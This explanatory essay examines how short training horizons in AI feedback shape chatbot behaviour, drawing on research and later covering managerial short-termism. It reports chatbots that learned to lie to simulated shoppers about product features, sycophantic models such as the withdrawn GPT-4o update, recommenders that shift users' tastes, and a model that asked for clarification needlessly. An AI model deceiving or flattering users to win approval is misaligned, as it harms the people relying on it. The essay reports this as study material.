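Raters can think ahead. An experienced teacher who compares a bare answer with a good hint may choose the hint because they expect it to help the pupil in the quiz, so the immediate rating includes a forecast. If raters could forecast perfectly, the one-step set-up would lose nothing, because they would act as a value function, scoring each response by the expected value of everything that follows from it. Some researchers want to rely on raters' foresight deliberately, as in a training method called MONA.

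Raters' forecasts are often wrong. Errors unrelated to the response partly average out over many ratings, but a response can also cause errors by changing what the rater expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that because a rater's score reflects the benefit they expect after reading the response, training can raise the score either by improving the real outcome or merely by making the rater too optimistic.

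Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves with a benefit of 0. If it falsely claims that a cheap set has 8K, the customer buys the set expecting a benefit of 1 but ends up with −1. The customer would therefore rate the lie one point higher than the truth at the end of the chat, but one point lower after delivery.

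### A test with a shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, a customer chose one of three options or bought nothing. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features. Each customer had one essential requirement and, in some versions, also wanted the lowest price.

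The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its decisions, and then chose the shop with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for the marketplace and 11,000 for each of two similar tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on courses. They kept 1,000 comparisons from each task for validation.

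A separate measure, the customer's *true utility*, was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

When the customer gave feedback at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for utility. Since only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. On average, customers would have been better off if they had all left without buying anything. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons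 without a separate reward model, utility was −0.51.

The proposed remedy is to show the evaluator the outcome of their decision. After the customer decides, a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution, and the customer compares the shops only after seeing it. With this change, PPO produced a utility of 0.18 and a satisfaction of 0.41. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because the chatbot's answer can't influence it, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for creating false hopes. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, utility was still 0.12.

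Feedback given in hindsight can correct only the problems that hindsight reveals. In one failed example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement but never found out about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested a version that revealed everything about all three options, which brought ratings and utility closer together.

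They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, asking questions from a menu, and rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

| Feedback used in training | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
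|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so their ratings barely indicated which chatbot would serve them better.

This is good evidence that approval can mislead training, but almost all the evaluators in the experiments were simulated, including every one that supplied training data. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. Its choice of shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulated customer that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

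The marketplace was also a hard case for raters, who depended on the chatbot for facts they couldn't check. A teacher comparing a hint with an answer can judge better. And the television's resolution was already fixed when the customer asked about it, so the simulation only had to reveal a hidden fact. Simulating how a year of tutoring will affect a pupil would be much harder, and a simulator that can't predict the effect can't correct a rater's mistake about it.

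Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight helps in principle. As with longer episodes, the further ahead the evaluator sees, the less the rewards beyond that point can distort a comparison between two policies, though the improvement is slow when γ is close to 1. The proof assumes the evaluator sees what actually happens next.

### Rewards for whole conversations

Designers can also let the conversation continue and score all of it at the end. A chatbot that lacks information should often ask for it, but a rater who sees only the question can't tell how the user will reply or how much the reply will improve the answer. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore trained on preferences between complete conversations.

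In the main experiment with the MTPO algorithm, one small language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with its own preferred way of learning. MTPO generates two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model compares them. A value function then passes the result back to the individual turns. The aim is a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. The researchers also tried a multi-turn version of ordinary RLHF, which scores each complete conversation.

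One of the systems they compared with these relied on the foresight of a judge, which chose between single replies and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. When the teacher had 3 billion parameters, the final judge preferred multi-turn RLHF to this system in 82% of comparisons, and a variant of MTPO to it in 95%. With a teacher of 770 million parameters, the figures were 55% and 72%.

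Poor forecasting can't explain the whole gap. In another system, the judge chose between replies after seeing how the conversation continued from each one. Among the RLHF versions, this system won only 48.5% of comparisons against the one that relied on foresight. Lang and colleagues suggest that such judgements go out of date because the later turns change as training changes the policy.

Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, judged the main results and also supplied the preferences for training, so those results measure how well each system learned to match that model's preferences. A smaller model judged the 48.5% comparison. Gemini Ultra's instructions favoured clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, and explicitly excluded whether the student understood the topic, so a teacher could score well at the end of the conversation even if the student couldn't pass a quiz.

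Gao and colleagues developed a simpler method called REFUEL, which doesn't need a value function. The chatbot talks to a simulated user for up to five turns. The program then returns to a random point in the conversation, generates a different reply there, and continues to the end again. An existing reward model scores both complete conversations. The difference between the two scores is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of how much better one reply was than the other. Training adjusts the policy so that

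ln[π′(a)/π(a)] − ln[π′(b)/π(b)] ≈ η × [R(a) − R(b)]

where a and b are the two replies, π and π′ are the old and new policies, R is the score of the conversation that followed, and η sets the size of the change. If reply a led to a score two points higher and η is 0.5, the new policy should make a about 2.7 times as likely relative to b as before.

The experiment used Llama-3-8B as the chatbot and a 70-billion-parameter model as the user. GPT-4 compared the trained chatbots with the original on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each one won. All three were trained with the same basic update rule.

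| What training optimised | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, in recorded conversations | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last reply, in the chatbot's own conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Replies at every turn, scored at the end (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

REFUEL did worse than the first method on the opening reply and better on all the later ones, as one would expect if it gives up some immediate appeal for a better conversation. But only about half of its average advantage comes from the longer horizon. The rest comes from training on the chatbot's own conversations, where it has to deal with the results of its earlier replies. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences at single turns are uncertain.

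Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, keep a reward for each reply but calculate it by looking ahead. A simulated user continues the conversation for up to three more turns, and the program scores the result as

task success − cost of length + interactivity

where the cost depends on the number of tokens and another language model judges interactivity. The reply's reward is the average score over several simulated continuations.

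In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but makes several unrequested choices, such as removing common words. The other reply is a question about what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question received a much higher reward when the calculation included the next two or three turns, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

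On simulated tasks, the trained 8-billion-parameter model did better than the original model, even when the original was prompted to ask questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, or about eight more problems out of 200, and the pass rate on coding problems rose from 11% to 13%, or about twelve more out of 600. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, Wu and colleagues report that their model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time participants spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Between the sixth and ninth turns, participants' ratings of the original fell, while ratings of the new model rose.

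The new model sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original. The study of people didn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, because neither of the other assistants had gone through the same training with immediate rewards. A simulated comparison on document writing did isolate that effect, and looking ahead worked better there.

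Whole-conversation rewards bring back the problem of credit assignment. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, divide one final reward among the chatbot's turns, with γ set to 1. A second network gives each turn a score s and learns to make the total predict whether the conversation succeeded. In one version of the method, turn k then receives the fraction

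exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

of the final reward, where the sum covers all the turns and τ controls how evenly the method spreads the reward. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, three turns would receive 67%, 24% and 9%.

One of the tasks Wang and colleagues use is mathematics tutoring, with a simulated student who reveals the problem a little at a time. In an example conversation, their method soon learned to give the most credit to the first reply, which dealt with an ambiguity, while scores for single tokens kept fluctuating. They report better results than with several other ways of dividing the reward. However, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the student understands it, so training takes account of a reply's effects up to the end of the lesson but not of how the student would do on a later quiz.

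Some outcomes arrive too rarely for any of these methods to learn from. A video service may find out only once a month whether a user renews, after making hundreds of recommendations. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) uses plentiful short-term feedback to produce a small set of reasonable policies, and scarce long-term feedback to choose between them. In its numerical example, a policy has 50 settings, and the short-term data are enough to set 49 of them correctly. The long-term data are then needed for only one setting, which reduces the number of long-term observations required by about 98%.

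One experiment combined short-term and long-term feedback in five-turn conversations with simulated users, such as a child or an expert. Short-term feedback trained a chatbot that could strike different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a satisfaction score for the whole conversation determined the best balance for each kind of user. This worked better than optimising each turn separately, which produced answers that seemed acceptable individually but made the whole conversation harmful.

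Rastogi and colleagues simulated all the long-term rewards in their experiments, and they acknowledge the lack of public data from real services. Their method needs fewer late outcomes but doesn't make them arrive sooner. It also depends on the short-term feedback being a good guide to most of the policy. If the best long-run policy is not in the small set, the method can't use long-term feedback to select it.

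Google researchers developed MTPO, and researchers from Microsoft and Meta worked on COLLABLLM and the turn-by-turn method. These are research experiments, so they don't show how the companies train their own chatbots.

### Feedback from deployed chatbots

Companies with millions of users can observe how those users behave, as well as asking hired raters to judge single responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers used such data in their work on the chatbots with invented personalities that people use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement, which they couldn't optimise directly because it is a statistic about many people's behaviour and has no gradient.

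The main reward came from trained annotators. Each annotator saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply. The engineers removed pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to give higher scores to longer replies or ones with more emojis.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five reactions from real users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. They used only two of these, continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. They found that data on users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality of annotators' preferences. They regard using such reactions effectively in reinforcement learning as an open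 problem. Even if it were solved, a thumbs-up would rate only one reply, and predicting whether the user continues would extend the horizon by ten minutes at most.

The development process as a whole took longer-term effects into account. Meta tested each new version on real users for seven days, and seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how intensively they used them. Engineers can keep what works and change what doesn't, so effects that take a week to appear can influence later versions even though they never enter the reward for a reply. But eight tests provide far less information than a large set of annotated replies. They also measured engagement, and people may use a chatbot more without being better off.

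In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account in May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

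OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. But it does show that short trials can miss the problem. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

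## What happens to effects that come after the training horizon?

If an effect comes after the training horizon, no reward depends on it, so training doesn't push the policy towards or away from it. The policy can still have such effects. For example, the fractions tutor may change how well a pupil judges a mortgage offer at age thirty. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, because the behaviour may still occur incidentally. Whether the pupil gets better or worse at judging mortgages depends on how the habits that earn reward during training happen to affect that skill.

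### Choosing the best of 1,000 policies

Suppose designers have 1,000 candidate policies and keep the one with the highest short-run score. Each policy also has a long-run effect that the designers care about but never measure. Express both in standard deviations from the average candidate, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A policy with a short-run score of s then has an expected long-run value of ρs. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24, so if ρ is −0.3, the chosen policy has an expected long-run value of

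−0.3 × 3.24 = −0.97

The chosen policy is therefore expected to be about one standard deviation worse than the average candidate in the long run, even though it was not selected for that. It has an 84% chance of being worse than average. Choosing from a million candidates instead of 1,000 would increase the expected loss to about 1.46 standard deviations.

A correlation of −0.3 between the short-run score and the long-run effect is easy to overlook. The score accounts for only 9% of the variation in the effect, and designers would have to follow about 85 policies to their long-run outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

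The same formula shows that a short horizon need not damage what lies beyond it. If the correlation ρ is zero, the expected harm is zero, however many candidates the designers choose from. If ρ is 0.3, the long run gains as much as it lost in the earlier example. Anyone who expects harm therefore needs a reason to expect a negative correlation. Often the reason is that both goods compete for something scarce, such as the pupil's time, as when a pupil spends a session copying answers instead of practising. But some qualities help with both, and a tutor that explains fractions clearly will probably improve today's exercises and the pupil's understanding in later life.

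Zero harm here also means only that the tutor is no worse than the average candidate. The average candidate could already be worse than the teachers the tutor replaces, if those teachers' methods survived because their former pupils did well.

### How a late effect can be selected after all

Unlike in this example, late effects in real products often influence which policy the designers choose. Designers retrain a system on data from people whom an earlier version has influenced, and companies test versions on users and keep the ones that do best, as Meta did in its seven-day tests. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for chatbots that serve people's long-term well-being, add that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better.

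Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by predicting better, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away is *hidden* if the learning method can't pick it up and *revealed* if it can.

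In one experiment, a program plays a game against its past self. At each step it either cooperates or defects. It gains 1 point if it cooperated at the previous step, loses half a point if it cooperates now, and loses another half-point either way. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −½, but at any single step, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. With the discount factor γ set to 0, a learner should therefore defect, and one trained with REINFORCE almost always did.

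Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of selection called population-based training. It runs several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the step size. The rewards and γ stayed the same, so the objective was still myopic, yet in large populations the learners often cooperated. A learner that cooperated one step ago collects its extra point now, so it tends to outscore the defectors when the outer layer compares them.

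Even without the outer layer, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. A program that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates just after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects just after defecting, for a reward of −½. The program therefore credits its current action with the benefit of the previous one, and cooperating can look as good as defecting.

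One remedy is to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level, though it sometimes stayed as high as 20% with small populations and frequent selection.

The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service. Seeing an article on a topic always raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. These faster and larger changes occurred only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks. Below that level, population-based training changed interests less than ordinary training did. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into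 the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit such an influence, but not how strong it is in real life.

A recommender can also have a direct incentive to change its users if its training horizon is long enough to include the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected the service to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised long-run engagement. A third had the same long horizon, but its objective also gave weight to the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed if the service had shown them items at random.

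The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged by each set of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender earned the most engagement by pushing users towards a small region of tastes, where the recommended items were worthless by the users' original standards. The short-run recommender pushed users in the same direction, but much less. This was a side effect, since its training did not account for how tastes would change. Selection can produce such side effects when an unmeasured effect correlates with the score. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which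 manipulation would be rewarded and that real users may change in more complicated ways.

### Google's users and their advertisements

Google has measured a late effect of this kind on real people. A search engine's advertising revenue is

searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × revenue per click

If Google showed 50% more ads and nothing else changed, revenue would rise by 50%. But people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them. If clicks per ad eventually fell by a third, the gain would disappear, and a larger fall would leave Google worse off. A week-long test would end before most of this learning had happened.

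*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google researchers separated users' learning from the immediate effect of a change. In an ordinary test, one group of users sees the old version and another sees the new one. The researchers ran such tests for about three months and then showed both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had seen before.

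This method gives no results until the treatment ends, so the researchers added another group. Each day they picked different people for it from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the old version, and showed them the new one. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw identical ads, but only the long-term group had had time to learn. The researchers tracked ten changes to the system this way. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

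People's willingness to click on ads could rise or fall. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, including how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Good ads made people more willing to click on later ones.

Google changed its products as a result. In 2011, it changed its ad-ranking formula to account for ads' long-term impact, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, say this was good for both users and the business. That is the company's own assessment, but Google would probably have decided against the change if it had tested only short-term revenue.

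An engineer who assumes that more advertising always hurts users in the long run can be wrong. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million US users. At the margin, users preferred the version with more advertising. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so the ads may have helped people find sites they would otherwise have missed.

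Google's experiments show that a company can take a late effect into account in its decisions if it is willing to wait for it. But this approach produces little data. The researchers remark on the oddity of having "extremely small data at Google", since each long-term study contributed only one data point to the models used to predict later effects.

### People who use chatbots for weeks

Google had a commercial reason to look for this effect, because it was losing clicks, but a chatbot company has less reason to find out whether its users are becoming lonelier or forgetting how to do their jobs. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review others' evidence on these questions. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on people's immediate preferences, with too little attention to later consequences, and they argue that it puts people's thinking,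 relationships, emotions and sense of self at risk. They also say that the behaviour such training encourages is not the only cause of these harms. The studies they review differ a good deal in how closely they connect a harm to training.

The closest research is on *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever its users think. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,075 people, including a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their social lives. Yet when people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not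 because its advice was better.

This result in people matches the negative correlation across the 1,000 policies, because the style that wins the comparison also lowers a long-run good. Training on such choices would therefore favour that style even if nobody intended the harm. This claim about training is an inference, since Ibrahim and colleagues varied the chatbot's style but did not train it on people's choices.

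Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal activations to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, and assigned people to the versions at random. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

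Attachment developed differently. People with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month. This sadness grew for everyone, but faster with the warm versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health.

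Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like warm behaviour later. The fall from 11 points to 4 reasonably supports this. But people still preferred the warm versions after twenty sessions, so collecting ratings a month later would weaken the push towards warmth without reversing it. Ratings of how engaging the chatbot is also don't measure how sad people feel without it, no matter when they are collected.

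Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour, as rated by another language model, had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on people's approval could explain this trend, but so could companies deliberately giving their chatbots friendlier personalities.

None of these experiments compared two chatbots that differed only in the time horizon of their training rewards. The shopping experiment with simulated hindsight made that comparison, but the outcome was a single purchase. A similar test for loneliness would require training two chatbots and then following their users for months.

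The evidence on loneliness is also less clear than the evidence on attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint MIT and OpenAI study, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. On average, people became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes.

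People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level. But people chose how long to chat, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the team's preregistered research questions, which concerned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation. The researchers assigned both of these at random.

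For a given amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, and dependence was lowest with a voice designed to be emotionally engaging. But people spent longer with that voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and the advantages of voice faded with heavier use. Comparing people at equal use leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping them talking. All the participants used the same underlying model, so the study connects these outcomes to the chatbot's design and people's habits but can't show what training contributed.

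Other studies found no effect or a beneficial one. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but felt no better as a result. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which companion chatbots improved well-being among people who already had a moderate social network, and others in which rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot made people more confident when they had that conversation with a person.

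Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also cite experiments in which help from AI made people less persistent and worse at performing on their own, and a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted access to a chatbot harmed learning. These studies connect the harm to how people use AI. A program that does a pupil's exercises takes away the practice, whatever reward its makers trained it on. Training matters if it makes a chatbot more likely to give the answer when a hint would do. Students who used tutoring programs built before today's chatbots learned more, and Denton and colleagues cite research from Nigeria as a sign that chatbots can help too when teachers or designers give pupils enough structure.

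## Do managers under quarterly earnings pressure behave in the same way?

Company managers face much the same conflict as the fractions tutor. A manager can raise this quarter's profit by cutting research, maintenance or customer service, and the harm may not appear for years. US rules require listed companies to report results every quarter, and executives have complained for decades that pressure for short-term earnings makes them neglect the long run. Economists have tested this claim with data from thousands of companies.

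Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, used a mathematical model to show that managers who want a high share price can still run a company badly when investors are rational. Many economists had dismissed this possibility. They argued that managers can't fool rational investors by inflating profits, so a manager who wants a high share price will run the company well.

### A market that managers cannot fool

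In Stein's model, a company's *natural earnings* in year t have a lasting part z, which drifts up or down by chance, and a temporary part v, which lasts only one year. Nobody can observe the two parts separately. The manager can also borrow from next year's earnings, for example by neglecting customers now and losing some of them later. Borrowing an amount b adds b to this year's earnings and takes c(b) from next year's. Investors therefore see earnings of

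eₜ = zₜ + vₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

Suppose shareholders require a yearly return of 10%. The first dollar of borrowing costs $1.10 next year, and each further dollar costs more, because the manager has to give up better and better investments. The company is therefore worth most if the manager borrows nothing.

Investors can't see the borrowing. When earnings rise by a dollar, they also can't tell how much of the rise will last, so they raise their forecast for every later year by a fraction α₀ of a dollar. If k is the variance of the yearly changes in the lasting part divided by the variance of the temporary part, then

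α₀ = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

With k = ½, α₀ is also ½. An extra dollar of earnings then raises the forecast for every later year by 50 cents, which adds $5 to the company's market value at a 10% return.

The manager sells a fraction π of their shares at this year's price and keeps the rest. Stein mentions several reasons why today's price might matter in this way, including the threat of a takeover, a need to issue new shares, and pay that depends on the share price. The manager keeps borrowing until another dollar would bring no further personal gain, which happens when

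c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

Here c′(b) is what the last dollar borrowed will cost next year. If π is zero, the cost is $1.10 and the manager borrows nothing. If π is just 5%, the cost is $1.45, so the manager gives up investments that would return as much as 45%, although shareholders would want every investment that returns more than 10%.

Suppose the cost of the last dollar borrowed rises by one cent for every million dollars of borrowing. The manager then borrows about $35 million each year and pays back about $44 million the next, so reported earnings are always about $9.5 million lower than they would be without borrowing. Investors can work this out and add the $9.5 million back when they estimate natural earnings, so the share price is right on average.

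But the manager can't easily stop. In the first year without borrowing, earnings would be $35 million lower than investors expected. Investors would mistake this for a fall in natural earnings and cut the company's value by about $174 million. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't borrow and investors didn't expect them to, but a manager could then gain by starting to borrow.

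The pressure depends on how well current earnings predict later ones. If α₀ were 0.05, as it might be for a start-up that hasn't finished its product, the manager would give up investments returning up to 19%, not 45%. The pressure also depends on investors being unable to see the borrowing. If they could, they would subtract its full cost from the share price, and the manager would borrow nothing, whatever the value of π. Stein therefore expects managers to protect spending on a new factory, which investors can easily identify, and to cut spending on things like customer service, which looks like ordinary running costs in the accounts.

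Stein's one case study is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that began financing small technology firms in 1980. At first, those firms' losses didn't appear in its reported profits. After accounting rules changed in 1985, they did, and Analog's yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. This fits the model, but a single company could have had other reasons for investing less.

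### What companies do under pressure

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. To make earnings smoother, 78% would sacrifice some value, though most of them would sacrifice only a small amount. Only 2% would make a large sacrifice. The executives were describing what they would do, but they have little reason to claim a fault of this kind if they don't have it.

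*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) compared companies' actual spending across quarters in which different amounts of the chief executive's shares were due to vest, or become free to sell. This is close to varying π in Stein's model. Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Investment grew more slowly when more shares were about to vest. In a 2013 version of the paper, an increase in vesting shares from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the growth in research spending by 0.11% of the company's total assets, which was 37% of the average growth in research spending.

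Other researchers have studied the effect of how often companies report. US companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, some earlier than others. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared companies that had just increased their reporting with companies that hadn't. Yearly investment in fixed assets fell by about 1.5 to 1.9% of total assets after the increase. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2020) also found fewer and weaker patents among companies that reported more often.

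*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets each year and the listed ones about 4%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. But companies choose whether to list, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used US tax returns for a similar comparison and found that listed companies invested more, mainly because they spent more on research.

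A fall in investment may also be a good thing, because some managers expand their companies more than shareholders want, and closer scrutiny can stop them. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group that supports quarterly reports, gives this explanation for the result of Kraft and colleagues, but Kraft and colleagues themselves concluded that short-sighted management was the best explanation. Their result doesn't fit Stein's model perfectly, though, since investors can see investment in fixed assets.

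The vesting study is the strongest evidence that managers act differently when they pay attention to the current share price, because the timing of vesting is close to random. It doesn't show how much value companies lose as a result.

### Is the whole economy short-sighted?

Kaplan (2018) argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that critics have warned about short-termism since around 1980, long enough for their predictions to come true, and that they have not. If companies had been neglecting their future all that time, their profits should have suffered, but US corporate profits were close to record levels. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies for years at a time, should also have made exceptional returns by funding the good projects that listed companies passed over, but on average they had not done so since the 1990s. Investors also paid high prices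 relative to current earnings, which suggests that they did value the future.

Roe (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Missing the Target*. Research spending in the US has not fallen, although it should have if stock markets were making companies short-sighted. Investment in buildings and equipment did weaken, but it also weakened in countries where stock markets matter less. Roe accepts that some companies cut worthwhile projects, but he doubts that the effect is large across the economy, partly because money one company pays to its shareholders can finance another company's investment.

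High profits are weaker evidence against underinvestment than they seem, because a company that passes up moderately good projects can report a high average return on the rest. Stein makes a similar point about share prices, which tend to rise when companies announce new investment. Some economists took this as a sign that managers weren't underinvesting, but the price should rise even more when they are, because managers who reject everything that returns less than 45% will announce only excellent projects. This selectiveness wouldn't explain the ordinary returns of venture capital, which are a bigger problem for the critics.

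Both bodies of evidence can be right. Most executives in the survey would accept only small sacrifices, and small losses at many companies are hard to find in national statistics. Also, the worst losses in Stein's model are in spending that company accounts don't show separately.

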